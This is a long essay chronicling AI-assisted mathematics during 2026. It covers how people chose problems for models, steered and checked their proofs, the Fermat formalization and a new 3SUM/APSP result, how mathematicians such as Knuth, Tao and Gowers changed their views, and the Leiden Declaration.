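People often chose the problem in a way that made it easier. Before Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a proof of the even case, he had tested the program on about a hundred sizes and knew it almost certainly worked. He also pointed the model to Knuth's note, which contained a full proof for odd m. Ho had already settled which statement was worth proving, although the resulting paper was, as Knuth reports him remarking, entirely the machine's doing.

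Parisi and Zamponi also knew what the answer had to be. Besides the published figures, they had unpublished calculations in which a + b came to 1 for a second kind of solution, where the function p changes sign. When the answer is already known, a model doesn't waste effort trying to refute a true statement.

OpenAI's unit distance prompt asked for either a proof or a disproof, so it did not indicate which was correct. People became involved afterwards, when OpenAI chose this success from a larger test to announce. It is fair to say that the model solved the problem autonomously, but people decided which of its answers deserved the attention of nine mathematicians. For Navier–Stokes, nobody knew what the answer would be, so OpenAI paid for agents to try both possibilities.

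The zeta-zero result is the only one in the table for which a model chose the question, and it did so by accident. Sumner had asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis. When a sub-agent's failed plan led to a better bound, Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it, according to Anthropic. People contributed little more than encouragement during the day and a half the agents were working, as Scientific American reported. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the argument, and two outside experts read the paper.

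Choosing can also mean picking one AI result out of many. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge's timeline for the proof starts with OpenAI's October 6 announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts the same day. Thousands of people could read about the determinant, and Alpöge saw that it might lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

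### Encouragement, housekeeping and mathematics

Several of the year's prompts include encouragement of the kind a sports coach might give. This is easy to confuse with mathematical help when both are called "guidance". As a rough test, a message is encouragement if someone who knew no mathematics could have written it.

Nearly all the messages from Sumner, who is not a mathematician, pass that test. Stappers's reminders to update the notes also pass, although they were more practically useful than "believe in yourself". His suggestion of the CP-SAT solver in the second attempt at the even case does not pass, because he had to know that such a tool existed and could handle circuits.

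Many users think encouraging the AI works. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who spent months testing Google's AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, told Quanta Magazine that it did better "when we were prompting with some positive reinforcement". Howlett compared the best approach to a schoolteacher's mix of praise and stern directions.

One plausible reason is that models can give very low odds of solving famous problems, which could make them less likely to keep trying. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude estimated a 0.05 percent chance that an effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within 40 days, and described any estimate above 0.5 percent as badly miscalibrated.

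But nobody has published a comparable run without the encouragement. In Sumner's case, "keep going" also started a second session with about 60 sub-agents, and a plain instruction to resume might have worked as well. The effect of OpenAI's demand for eight hours of work on cycle double covers is equally hard to judge, because up to 64 agents running for just under an hour may have done much more than eight hours of work in total. The extra computation probably accounts for most of the effect in both cases.

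Mathematical guidance is rarer in the table. The clearest example is Alpöge's early work on the Riemann hypothesis, when he chose the approach and found the right setting for it. Giving that direction required years of number theory. Parisi and Zamponi gave less guidance, pointing out inconsistencies in an early version of their proof.

OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt falls in between, since it combines demands for effort with a warning about the hardest step.

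### Steering from February to November

People had to do less routine work to keep the models running as the year went on. In February, Stappers had to keep restarting and reminding Claude. By August, Claude could manage dozens of sub-agents on its own and have some of them re-prove a result from scratch. Anthropic counted 2,400 shell commands and hundreds of Python scripts in the second zeta-zero session. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

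This improvement came partly from better models and partly from people building the reminders into software. OpenAI used Codex to pass ideas between groups of agents working on Navier–Stokes, which served a similar purpose to Stappers's plan.md file on a much larger scale.

Mathematical guidance didn't shrink in the same way. People gave none for the odd case in February, and they gave more for the Riemann proof in November than for any other result in the table. The two problems were very different, so these results are weak evidence of a trend. A fair comparison would test models from different months on the same problem with the same amount of help.

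The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to providing a comparison, because people had also given it to models with much less guidance. Sumner's two sessions produced only the bound on the share of zeros, and OpenAI's attempt in early September produced no proof. The model behind the October release ruled out zeros with real parts above 7/8, a large advance but still far from the ½ that the hypothesis requires.

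In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. He quoted Christian Szegedy, an early researcher in AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". The earlier attempts support Marcus's argument, but they used other models, and at least Sumner's was much shorter than Alpöge's. Nobody has reported giving the November model only the conjecture and six weeks of computation, so his conclusion is plausible but untested.

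Marcus put the human guidance at "a period of months", and Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine also described months of expert-guided work, according to Torres. Alpöge's own timeline is 41 days, from October 6 to November 16. The longer figure probably includes the wider collaboration he says he had with Claude in recent months.

A person could get a research-level result in October with less effort than Stappers needed in February, but a specialist still had to work out how to approach the hardest problem solved in 2026.

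### Checking and explaining

The way people checked results changed more than the way they steered the AI. Knuth checked Claude's rule by writing a proof himself. By the autumn, mathematicians were waiting for Lean to verify their results before announcing them. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had Lean proofs for the three results they published in September. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported the next day that they had held back a fourth result, about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker viscosity, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

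Eight days before the Riemann announcement, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any such claim. Torres lists them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? Software can almost completely determine whether the code compiles and proves the stated theorem. Finding out whether it relies on a kernel bug takes several independent checkers. People who understand the mathematics still have to compare the formal statement with the informal one, and for the Riemann hypothesis they had to read only one line.

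Explaining a proof has no such shortcut. The table's "Explained" column shows that AI wrote the accounts of the easier results, while people wrote most of the accounts that other mathematicians used to understand the harder ones. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample two days after Alpöge posted it, and nine mathematicians rewrote the unit distance proof. The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the Riemann hypothesis to a packed lecture theatre at Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The audience could already be certain that the theorem was true and came to find out why.

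### Scales of autonomy

Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a paper about its agent Aletheia, proposed two separate ratings for each AI-assisted result. The first records whether people did most of the work, people and AI did it together, or AI did essentially all of it. The second rates the mathematics as negligible novelty, minor novelty, publishable research, a major advance or a landmark breakthrough. Giving both ratings is useful because headlines such as "AI solves open problem" usually omit this information.

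Terence Tao helps maintain a wiki that sorts AI contributions to the Erdős problems by type. It has separate lists for solutions that AI produced alone, joint work with people, literature searches, and formalizations. It also notes when someone later finds an older solution, as happened with many of the early claims.

How Knuth's odd case scores on DeepMind's first rating depends on what counts as the result. Claude found the six-row rule essentially autonomously, since Stappers contributed only housekeeping. But the theorem that a decomposition exists for every odd m was a collaboration, because Knuth wrote the proof. It is better to treat the theorem as the result, because Knuth had asked for a rule that always works. The wiki's approach would credit Claude with the construction and Knuth with the proof, which is more informative than either label.

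Models supplied both the rule and the proof in the even case, so it rates as more autonomous than the odd case, though it got far less attention. Both cases rate between minor and publishable in novelty. The strongest evidence for rating them publishable is Park's papers on any number of dimensions, which were joint work between a mathematician and several models.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a landmark breakthrough and a collaboration between people and AI. Many of the October results were close to fully autonomous, but most of them were much less important. A high autonomy rating therefore doesn't show that a result is important.

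Neither system accounts well for the work of choosing the problem. Ho's proof would get the same rating even if he had first given GPT-5.4 Pro a false statement and lost a week on it. Describing the eight tasks takes more space than a label, but it records this work.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

In October, two computer scientists published a conventional paper, developed from an AI proof, on two problems that students meet early in a computer science degree.

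The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. In the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, for example, −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. Trying every set of three takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list, picks one number, and adds it to the lowest and highest of the remaining numbers. If the sum is below zero, the method replaces the low number with the next one up, and if the sum is above zero, it replaces the high number with the next one down. Each pass takes at most n steps and there are n numbers to pick, so the total is about n².

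The second problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a road map with n places. The textbook method is to take each place in turn as a possible stop and check, for every pair, whether going through that stop is shorter. This takes n³ steps, because there are n stops and n² pairs to check for each one.

Computer scientists had found small savings in the running time of 3SUM and APSP, but the savings grew more slowly than any fixed power of n. Many therefore assumed that the exponents, 2 for 3SUM and 3 for APSP, were the best possible. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

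The new exponents have no practical value. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6 percent smaller than n², and the list would need about 10^376 numbers before it was half of n². The algorithm's extra complexity would slow any real program far more than the smaller exponent would speed it up. The result matters because a large theory, much of it developed by Vassilevska Williams, rested on the two assumptions.

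One example from that theory is the problem of deciding whether any three of n points lie on a straight line. If we turn each number x in a 3SUM list into the point (x, x³), three different points lie on a line exactly when their x values add up to zero. A fast test for lines would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3SUM, which people took as evidence that no such test exists. The new algorithm removes that evidence, but it doesn't give a faster test for lines, because the argument only turns 3SUM into the line problem and not the reverse.

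In 2010, Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed that several other network problems have algorithms faster than n³ if and only if all-pairs shortest paths does. One of them is finding three places whose connecting links have a negative total length. Each of those problems now has a faster algorithm too.

Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note about the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. She and Alman then simplified it and strengthened the result. Will Sawin had similarly improved the unit distance proof in May. Of the eight tasks, the model supplied the ideas and the proof, and the two specialists did the checking and explaining.

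The simplification may prove more useful than the exponents. An algorithm that saves almost nothing is interesting mainly because somebody might push the idea further, which is much easier if they understand it. Researchers also have to work out which hardness results have lost their support and which problems have become easier. AI can help with that work, but the model's proof didn't include it.

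### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In the Fermat formalization, people did almost none of the proving and had other tasks. Andrew Wiles had published the proof in 1995, so Claude needed no new mathematical idea for the theorem. It had to write every step in Lean, including the many steps that human authors skip and the theorems from other papers that Wiles relied on.

The computer scientist Jan Bergstra had proposed this about ten years after Wiles's proof. In 2024, Buzzard started a community project at Imperial College London, and people expected it to take years. The plan for its first phase was 86 pages long.

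Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, wanted to see how far Claude could get. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success in the first attempts, but then lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

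Peng then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform he and his collaborators at Columbia had designed. It keeps a shared map of theorem statements, with arrows showing which depend on which, and the agents used the map to decide what to prove next. This reduced the damage when an agent forgot earlier work. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean compiles faster. It describes each theorem in ordinary language so that an agent can find one it needs instead of proving it again.

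Dozens of agents then proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The proof follows an exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The agents wrote about six billion output tokens, roughly 200 times as many as the zeta-zero sessions and about a twentieth as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

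Anthropic says that Claude worked "largely autonomously", with only occasional high-level instructions as mathematical input. In one, Peng wrote that the "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". (This Jacobian is a geometric object attached to a curve and is unrelated to the Jacobian conjecture.) In another, Peng told the agents to get a theorem of Barry Mazur's done soon. These messages contain no proofs, but Peng had to know the structure of the argument to see which parts the rest would depend on. This guidance went beyond encouragement, though it contributed less than the ideas Alpöge gave Claude.

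The larger human contribution was the platform, Prove2Me. The same company had tried the same theorem without it and failed. The 11 days in which the agents worked "largely autonomously" don't include the work that went into the platform, although future projects can reuse it. Anthropic researchers later tried Prove2Me on a smaller scale, with three personal Claude subscriptions, and in three days the agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

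The Fermat proof was comparatively easy to check. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. Buzzard also reviewed the proof and called it an extraordinary achievement, noting that the code covers algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory. Because parts of the proof build on other parts, he concluded that such code is now "robust enough to be built upon", which he considered the most significant result for other projects.

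Buzzard also thinks the result is a big step towards automatically formalizing the modern literature. That would expose errors in published papers and save referees work. It would especially help with AI-written mathematics, which he says currently takes people a great deal of effort to check. His comments appear in Anthropic's announcement, so they are not an independent review, but he is about as well placed as anyone to judge because he led the project that Claude overtook.

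The formalization lacks some of what a human one would have produced. Claude's agents only had to prove the theorem, while a team working through Wiles's argument for years would also have to decide which definitions other people will want to reuse and how to organize them. Mathlib's volunteers can't read 13 million lines before accepting them into a shared library, so somebody has to pick out the useful parts and shorten them. Anthropic published a written walk-through with the code, and says a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow.

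## How individual mathematicians' views changed during 2026

By late November, readers using AI were sending Donald Knuth more reports of mistakes in his books than he could check, a problem similar to the one Mathlib's volunteers faced. Knuth had grown more impressed with AI over the year, and his change of mind is unusually easy to follow because he posts notes about AI on his website.

### Twenty questions for ChatGPT

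In April 2023, Knuth thought up 20 questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. He wanted to see what form the answers took, though he didn't need them. He sent his comments to Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica.

Knuth (2023) called ChatGPT's answers "extremely impressive" and thought the writing was better than 99 percent of what people produce. But some of the facts were invented. One answer described Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* as having 51 chapters in three titled parts. The chapter counts for the parts do add up to 51, but the book has 77 chapters. ChatGPT also cited a wartime letter by Winston Churchill that Knuth believed was a total fabrication.

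In one question from his own field, Knuth asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for a particular binomial coefficient. The correct value is 0, but Mathematica returned 1. ChatGPT got both facts wrong, answering that Mathematica returned 0 and that 0 was incorrect.

In 2023, Knuth wondered how anyone trains an AI "to make up such convincing lies". He decided that the topic was important but "emphatically not for me", and that he would stick to work that was authentic and trustworthy. So he already found the technology remarkable, but complained that he couldn't rely on it. A month later, Wolfram gave GPT-4 one of Knuth's programming questions, and Knuth thought the answer was the best possible.

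### From February to May

In the February note on the cycle problem, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI" one of these days. His old complaint about such systems didn't apply to Claude's rule, because he could run the program and then prove that it works. He also called the result a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving". In the March version, he still considered himself much less qualified to write about language models than about his usual subjects.

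On his news page, Knuth announced the note under the heading "'AI' greatly surprised me for the first time". The next item, from March, concerns a problem that goes back to a 1974 paper by Edsger Dijkstra, which showed how a network of simple processors can recover from any faulty state by itself, even though no processor sees the whole network. In 1985 Knuth and the students in his Stanford seminar tried to do this with fewer states per processor and failed. It proved the toughest of the fifty or so problems he tackled with students in the seminar over the years. Keston Aquino-Michaels, who also worked on the cycle problem, has now found exact solutions for up to six processors and better bounds for up to ten. He used language models as research agents, along with Lean and programs that solve logical constraints.

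In May, GPT-5.4 made three improvements to one of Knuth's older notes. Knuth also reports that his friend Soojin Nam used Claude to find a serious bug in a program that Knuth had put online in the early 2000s as an especially instructive example.

In all these cases, someone else had used the model and brought the result to Knuth, who still puts "AI" in quotation marks. He was judging finished work, mostly from people he knew, which is a much more favorable sample of what models produce than the answers to his 20 questions.

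### Too many error reports

Knuth has long paid $2.56 to the first reader to find each mistake in certain of his books. He used to worry that he was getting too few reports. His news page still has a plea for readers to confirm that some of his hardest exercises are correct, because he suspected that nobody had checked them carefully.

A newer item near the top of the same page is headed "Help, I'm drowning!" Knuth explains there that the rise of "AI" has brought him more reports than he can handle and he has had to declare a temporary moratorium. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026), he will not look at reports sent after November 25 until he has published an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. His list of books for which he welcomes new reports was empty.

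Most of the recent reports Knuth sampled were about mistakes that other readers had already found, as one would expect if many people run similar models on the same books. So the number of reports is a poor measure of how many undiscovered mistakes the books contain, and it isn't evidence that the models are reporting mistakes that don't exist. Corrections are held up because Knuth insists on checking them himself. He applied the same standard in 2023, wanting his work to be trustworthy.

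### The December lecture

On December 3, Knuth gave his annual Christmas lecture at Stanford, titled "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". The advance description, in Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), calls the new tools "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" and now "amazingly helpful", which is far from his earlier "emphatically not for me". It says the lecture would draw on his own experience of writing new material and revising the existing volumes.

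According to press coverage, Knuth received as many as 300 error reports on some days. Faisal says they began around May, with emails that listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200. Knuth told the audience that he wished people had found the mistakes earlier. One agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a fix.

Faisal also reports that Knuth felt the world changing around him in December 2025. But Knuth wrote on his page that his first great surprise came in February 2026, and what he wrote at the time is better evidence than a later recollection. Faisal's dates may be unreliable, because the article places an exchange with Wolfram about a GPT-written program in 2022, while Knuth's page dates their correspondence about ChatGPT to April 2023.

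The lost time matters to Knuth, who is 88. After watching the lecture, hiblick (2026) pointed out in *Donald Knuth, Near The End* that Knuth has been working on *The Art of Computer Programming* since 1962 and has yet to start volumes five, six and seven.

### February: "not about to replace mathematicians"

Two weeks before Knuth's note, other mathematicians were arguing about the first round of First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research questions. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded at the time that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organizers, thought the correct AI proofs had the flavor of 19th-century mathematics.

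People reacted to the same results in opposite ways. Kevin Barreto, who had recently used AI to solve an Erdős problem, was somewhat disappointed. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were in shock. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three clearly correct answers from public models, and the organizers' own runs produced two.

The verdict was a fair description of those scores, but it came out on the day the organizers released their solutions, before experts had vetted most of the entries. Litt later drew a much broader conclusion from the test, writing that the technology is very likely "bigger than the computer", Quanta Magazine reported.

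### April: a new tool

By spring, many mathematicians had found uses for the models. Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he could do an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier, though most experiments still failed. Ravi Vakil and two colleagues got a proof of a simple case from a Google system, and the proof's clarity gave them the idea for the general case. Vakil at first thought he would have found the proof himself with enough time, but then said he wasn't sure.

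None of the people Quanta interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians. Terence Tao compared the models to jumping robots that can sometimes get to the top of a six-foot wall but are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". He said people climb one step at a time but can plan a route. Litt expected that within 20 years AI would produce mathematics that is better, in many measurable ways, than any human mathematician's.

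Tao's comparison held up better on planning than on difficulty. Seven months later, Claude did most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which is as close to an Everest as mathematics has, but the approach came from Alpöge.

In April, mathematicians worried mostly about students and bad papers. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame had stopped assigning much homework because AI was writing so many of the answers, and he despaired of the "ocean of slop" reaching journals. Tao also worried that students would not build their mental muscles.

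### After the unit distance result

OpenAI's disproof in May changed what people thought the models could do by themselves. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once looked for a counterexample, said he would have accepted the model's answer into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*.

In 2000, Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics and people would concentrate on deeper ideas. He didn't expect it to last, because he thought that during the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform research completely.

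In May 2026, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof. Over the summer, GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). He was glad to have the solutions but found the experience strange and "not particularly pleasant".

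Gowers's main concern is what he calls the possible destruction of mathematical culture. If few people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously while no community understands it. He compares this to old areas of mathematics that survive only in papers nobody reads.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London was much more cheerful than Gowers. Using GPT-5.5 Pro, Saha did routine work in a day that would previously have taken weeks. He felt he was becoming the conductor of an orchestra after years of playing all the instruments. Much of the difference in mood is probably because Saha was describing routine work, while Gowers had seen a model solve problems he was working on himself.

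### The congress in Philadelphia

The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in July. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 of the mathematicians who attended, from new graduate students to Fields Medal winners, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future.

Mathematicians most often used AI to find techniques in unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. AI now points him to the results he needs, and he reads them with more motivation. He also asks it to fill gaps in proofs, but only after he has worked out what the project is about and which methods to use. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule) with properties he needed for a larger project.

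Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon said his colleagues feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems. He said younger mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established.

Interviews like these show which arguments people find convincing, and one person's dated statements can show whether they have changed their mind, but neither shows how many mathematicians hold each view. Reporters tend to quote prominent people, whose jobs are safer than those of the graduate students Avigad was describing. Some of those quoted also have ties to AI companies. Ernest Ryu, who used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture in 2025, now works at OpenAI, and Tsimerman announced at the congress that he was joining its safety team.

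Mathematicians may also hide their worries from reporters. At the big annual mathematics meeting in January, Quanta Magazine heard many nervous jokes about becoming obsolete, but everyone insisted on the record that AI would be a helper. Published interviews therefore probably make the profession look somewhat more optimistic than it is.

### Yu Deng: people will move to harder work

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the congress, expects mathematicians to come up with new theories and frameworks while AI works out technical details. He told Understanding AI that as AI gets stronger, people will redefine what counts as a detail.

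This view has strong historical support. Calculations that once counted as research now take a keystroke, and mathematicians moved on to questions that computers couldn't answer. Jordan Ellenberg made the same argument in a 2014 book and predicted that people would relabel whatever machines learned to do as "computation".

OpenAI's non-sofic group, one of the ten August results, filled a gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. They quickly wrote a new paper that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof, and that AI was not yet producing them. Similarly, in May, four mathematicians used the idea behind the unit distance disproof to refute the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

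But the argument from history depends on people always finding harder work that machines can't do. Calculators never gained new abilities, so mathematicians had time to adjust. AI went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months. Deng's prediction is also hard to test, because anything AI learns to do can be called a detail afterwards. Naming a task in advance would be a clearer test, and many people at the congress named theory-building, the work of inventing new definitions and frameworks.

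Training new mathematicians is a further difficulty. Graduate students learn by solving manageable research problems, which are the ones AI can most easily take over. Without that practice, they can't move on to harder work.

### Jacob Tsimerman: AI will soon be better

Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the same ceremony, told Understanding AI he was quite confident that AI would "very shortly" be far better than people at what professional mathematicians currently do.

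Tsimerman bases this partly on how earlier claims about AI's limits turned out. People said that models that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that models that did well in competitions would never do research. He sees no reason why theory-building should be different. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI similarly said that mathematicians tend to judge current models without considering the trend. But Burnham thought the evidence in July was consistent with AI either learning to build theories or never doing so.

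Predictions that assumed a stable limit on AI's abilities were soon outdated. Over the summer, The Decoder wrote that the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI's agents solved one of them in early September.

The Riemann proof supports Tsimerman's claim more strongly than anything he could cite in July, because Claude suggested the long chain of theta lifts that may turn out to be a new framework. It doesn't establish his whole claim, because mathematicians also choose problems and explain proofs, and AI was noticeably worse at explaining. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped rewrite the unit distance proof, told The Washington Post that the best models explain the easy parts at length and rush through the hard ones. This may be the next limit AI overcomes, but it had not done so as of November.

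Tsimerman now works for a company that benefits when people believe his forecast, but one reason he gave for speaking up was that he wanted to use the attention from his prize to direct people into AI safety. In early August he helped organize a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices on what would be left for mathematicians to do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the attendees discussed several possible futures, including one in which AI makes the discoveries and mathematicians choose among them, like museum curators.

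### Tao, Litt and Venkatesh: the aim is to understand

Tao began his public lecture at the congress by assuming that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research, and asked what mathematicians should then want. In the essay version, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he lists goals such as solving problems, developing theories, training students, understanding the world and creating beautiful work. In the past, progress on one goal usually helped with the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which students then learned and others applied.

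AI can separate these goals, because it can solve a problem without anyone learning anything. Tao warns that a measure stops being useful when people aim only at it, and the number of solved problems is such a measure. He describes five stages that a result should go through. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and finally the result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the others, so Tao expects proofs to pile up after verification.

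Better writing would not fully solve the problem. In a proof written by a person, an awkward passage or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down there. AI can remove these signs when it polishes a proof. As a young man, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

William Thurston's early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, is an example of the danger. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems but explained the ideas behind them much less well. Other mathematicians left the field, and it died out, as Understanding AI recounts from Thurston's 1994 essay. AI could cause the same decline in many fields at once.

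Litt has described both a hopeful and a bleak version of this future. In the hopeful one, mathematicians enter a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with guides who can explain the proofs. Litt thinks they would be thrilled and immediately start asking questions. At the August meeting, he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" about the bleak version, in which nobody has any reason to become an expert and human knowledge of the subject disappears. He considers that extreme outcome unlikely but told The Washington Post that mathematicians need to act.

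Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study told Quanta Magazine that there are infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that human values determine which ones people pick. He worries that mathematicians will lose their direct experience of understanding if AI does too much of the work.

The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire, who wrote the essay "The Dark Night of Mathematics" in late July, regards much of this as false comfort. According to The Decoder's summary, he imagines a librarian who could instantly finish every story an author began, in a million variations. The author might keep writing, but Hampshire asks why anyone should have to. He thinks the value of mathematics lies in creating something new, and that reading about it is no replacement.

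Hampshire is right that the emphasis on understanding won't satisfy everyone, since many people became mathematicians to discover things. It is still the most robust of the three positions, because it doesn't depend on what AI will be unable to do. Its weakness is that governments and universities pay mathematicians partly to produce results, and they may be less willing to pay people to understand results that AI has already produced. Two people at the congress pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study.

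### October: one problem, three models

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts appeared less than two months after Tao published his essay warning of an age of proof abundance. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, recognized almost none of the listed problems. He called the list "truly esoteric" and asked how so many results would advance mathematics, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026).

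Verhoeff did not doubt the models' abilities, because he had spent the past year working with them on a problem D. H. Lehmer posed in 1965. The problem can be described using a row of dancers in colored clothes, where dancers in the same color look identical. At each step, two neighbors swap places. Lehmer conjectured that the row can go through every arrangement and return to the start without repeating any, apart from a few unavoidable short detours. For six dancers in three colors, two of each, there are 90 arrangements, and the route takes 96 steps. Like Knuth's problem, it involves finding a Hamiltonian cycle, or something close to one, by a method that works for every size.

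In December 2025, Verhoeff found that GPT-5.2 still made very basic mistakes. By May, he thought Claude Opus 4.7 was a capable assistant. With AI's help, he produced a proof of about 150 pages. In September, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 the problem without showing it the long proof, and within hours it found two new ideas that led to a proof of fewer than 30 pages. He had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful.

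This is some of the better evidence that the models improved during the year, because the same person gave them the same problem six months apart. But it is only one problem, and the account comes from a university press release. Verhoeff's opinion changed along with the results. He now thinks AI is changing mathematics far more than the pocket calculator or computer algebra did, and he wants universities to rethink how they teach it.

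Tao also changed his mind between April and October about how much of the old way of working would survive. In an October interview called "No More Heroes", he said that mathematics was moving into an industrial era of much larger projects, and that the picture of a lone genius working in an attic belonged to a heroic age (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). He thought exciting new things were becoming possible but that "some things are being lost". AI's usefulness didn't surprise him, because he had predicted in 2023 that it could be a reliable coauthor by 2026.

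### After the Riemann proof

At a dinner on November 19, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how long AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years. Aaronson replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore. He woke up the next morning to Alpöge's announcement. He describes this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive 2021 term for language models, which Aaronson uses ironically.

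Yates (2026) suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played that move in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it was so strange that experts at first took it for a mistake. Yates expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them. The comparison fits the surprise better than the division of labor, because AlphaGo chose its move without help, while Alpöge spent weeks guiding Claude.

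Kevin Buzzard had promoted computer-checked proof for years and had welcomed Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The Riemann proof passed every check he had recommended, but according to McBurnett, he said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Checking had been the hard part of Buzzard's program. A computer could now do it in minutes, which left him with the question Tao had raised in July.

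Tao said in his lecture that mathematicians were very close to having a major result that was proved and verified but that no human could explain. Such a result appeared four months later. Tao had also proposed that authors should not publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge did not follow this rule, because he released his proof before he had mastered large parts of it.

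Tao's standard is better for judging whether a proof is finished than for deciding when to release it. Waiting to meet it would have delayed other people's work on the code. Because the code was public, others could check it within a day and shorten it drastically within a week, and Michael Rubinstein could start writing a guide.

Litt imagined that visitors to his library would first ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November the proof was available and mathematicians did start asking about it, but they had no guide who could explain it.

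## How the profession responded: declarations, conference rules and hiring

In June, mathematicians and computer scientists began to change how they share papers, run conferences and hire people. These changes are better evidence of what a profession believes than interviews are, because most of them required somebody to give up time or an advantage. The first response, a public declaration, was also the easiest to join.

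### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on June 2. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the group, traced the idea to a conversation in a Cambridge pub, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*.

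The declaration lists five features of mathematics that the group wants to preserve:

- Proofs make a result certain and also explain why it is true.
- Named authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
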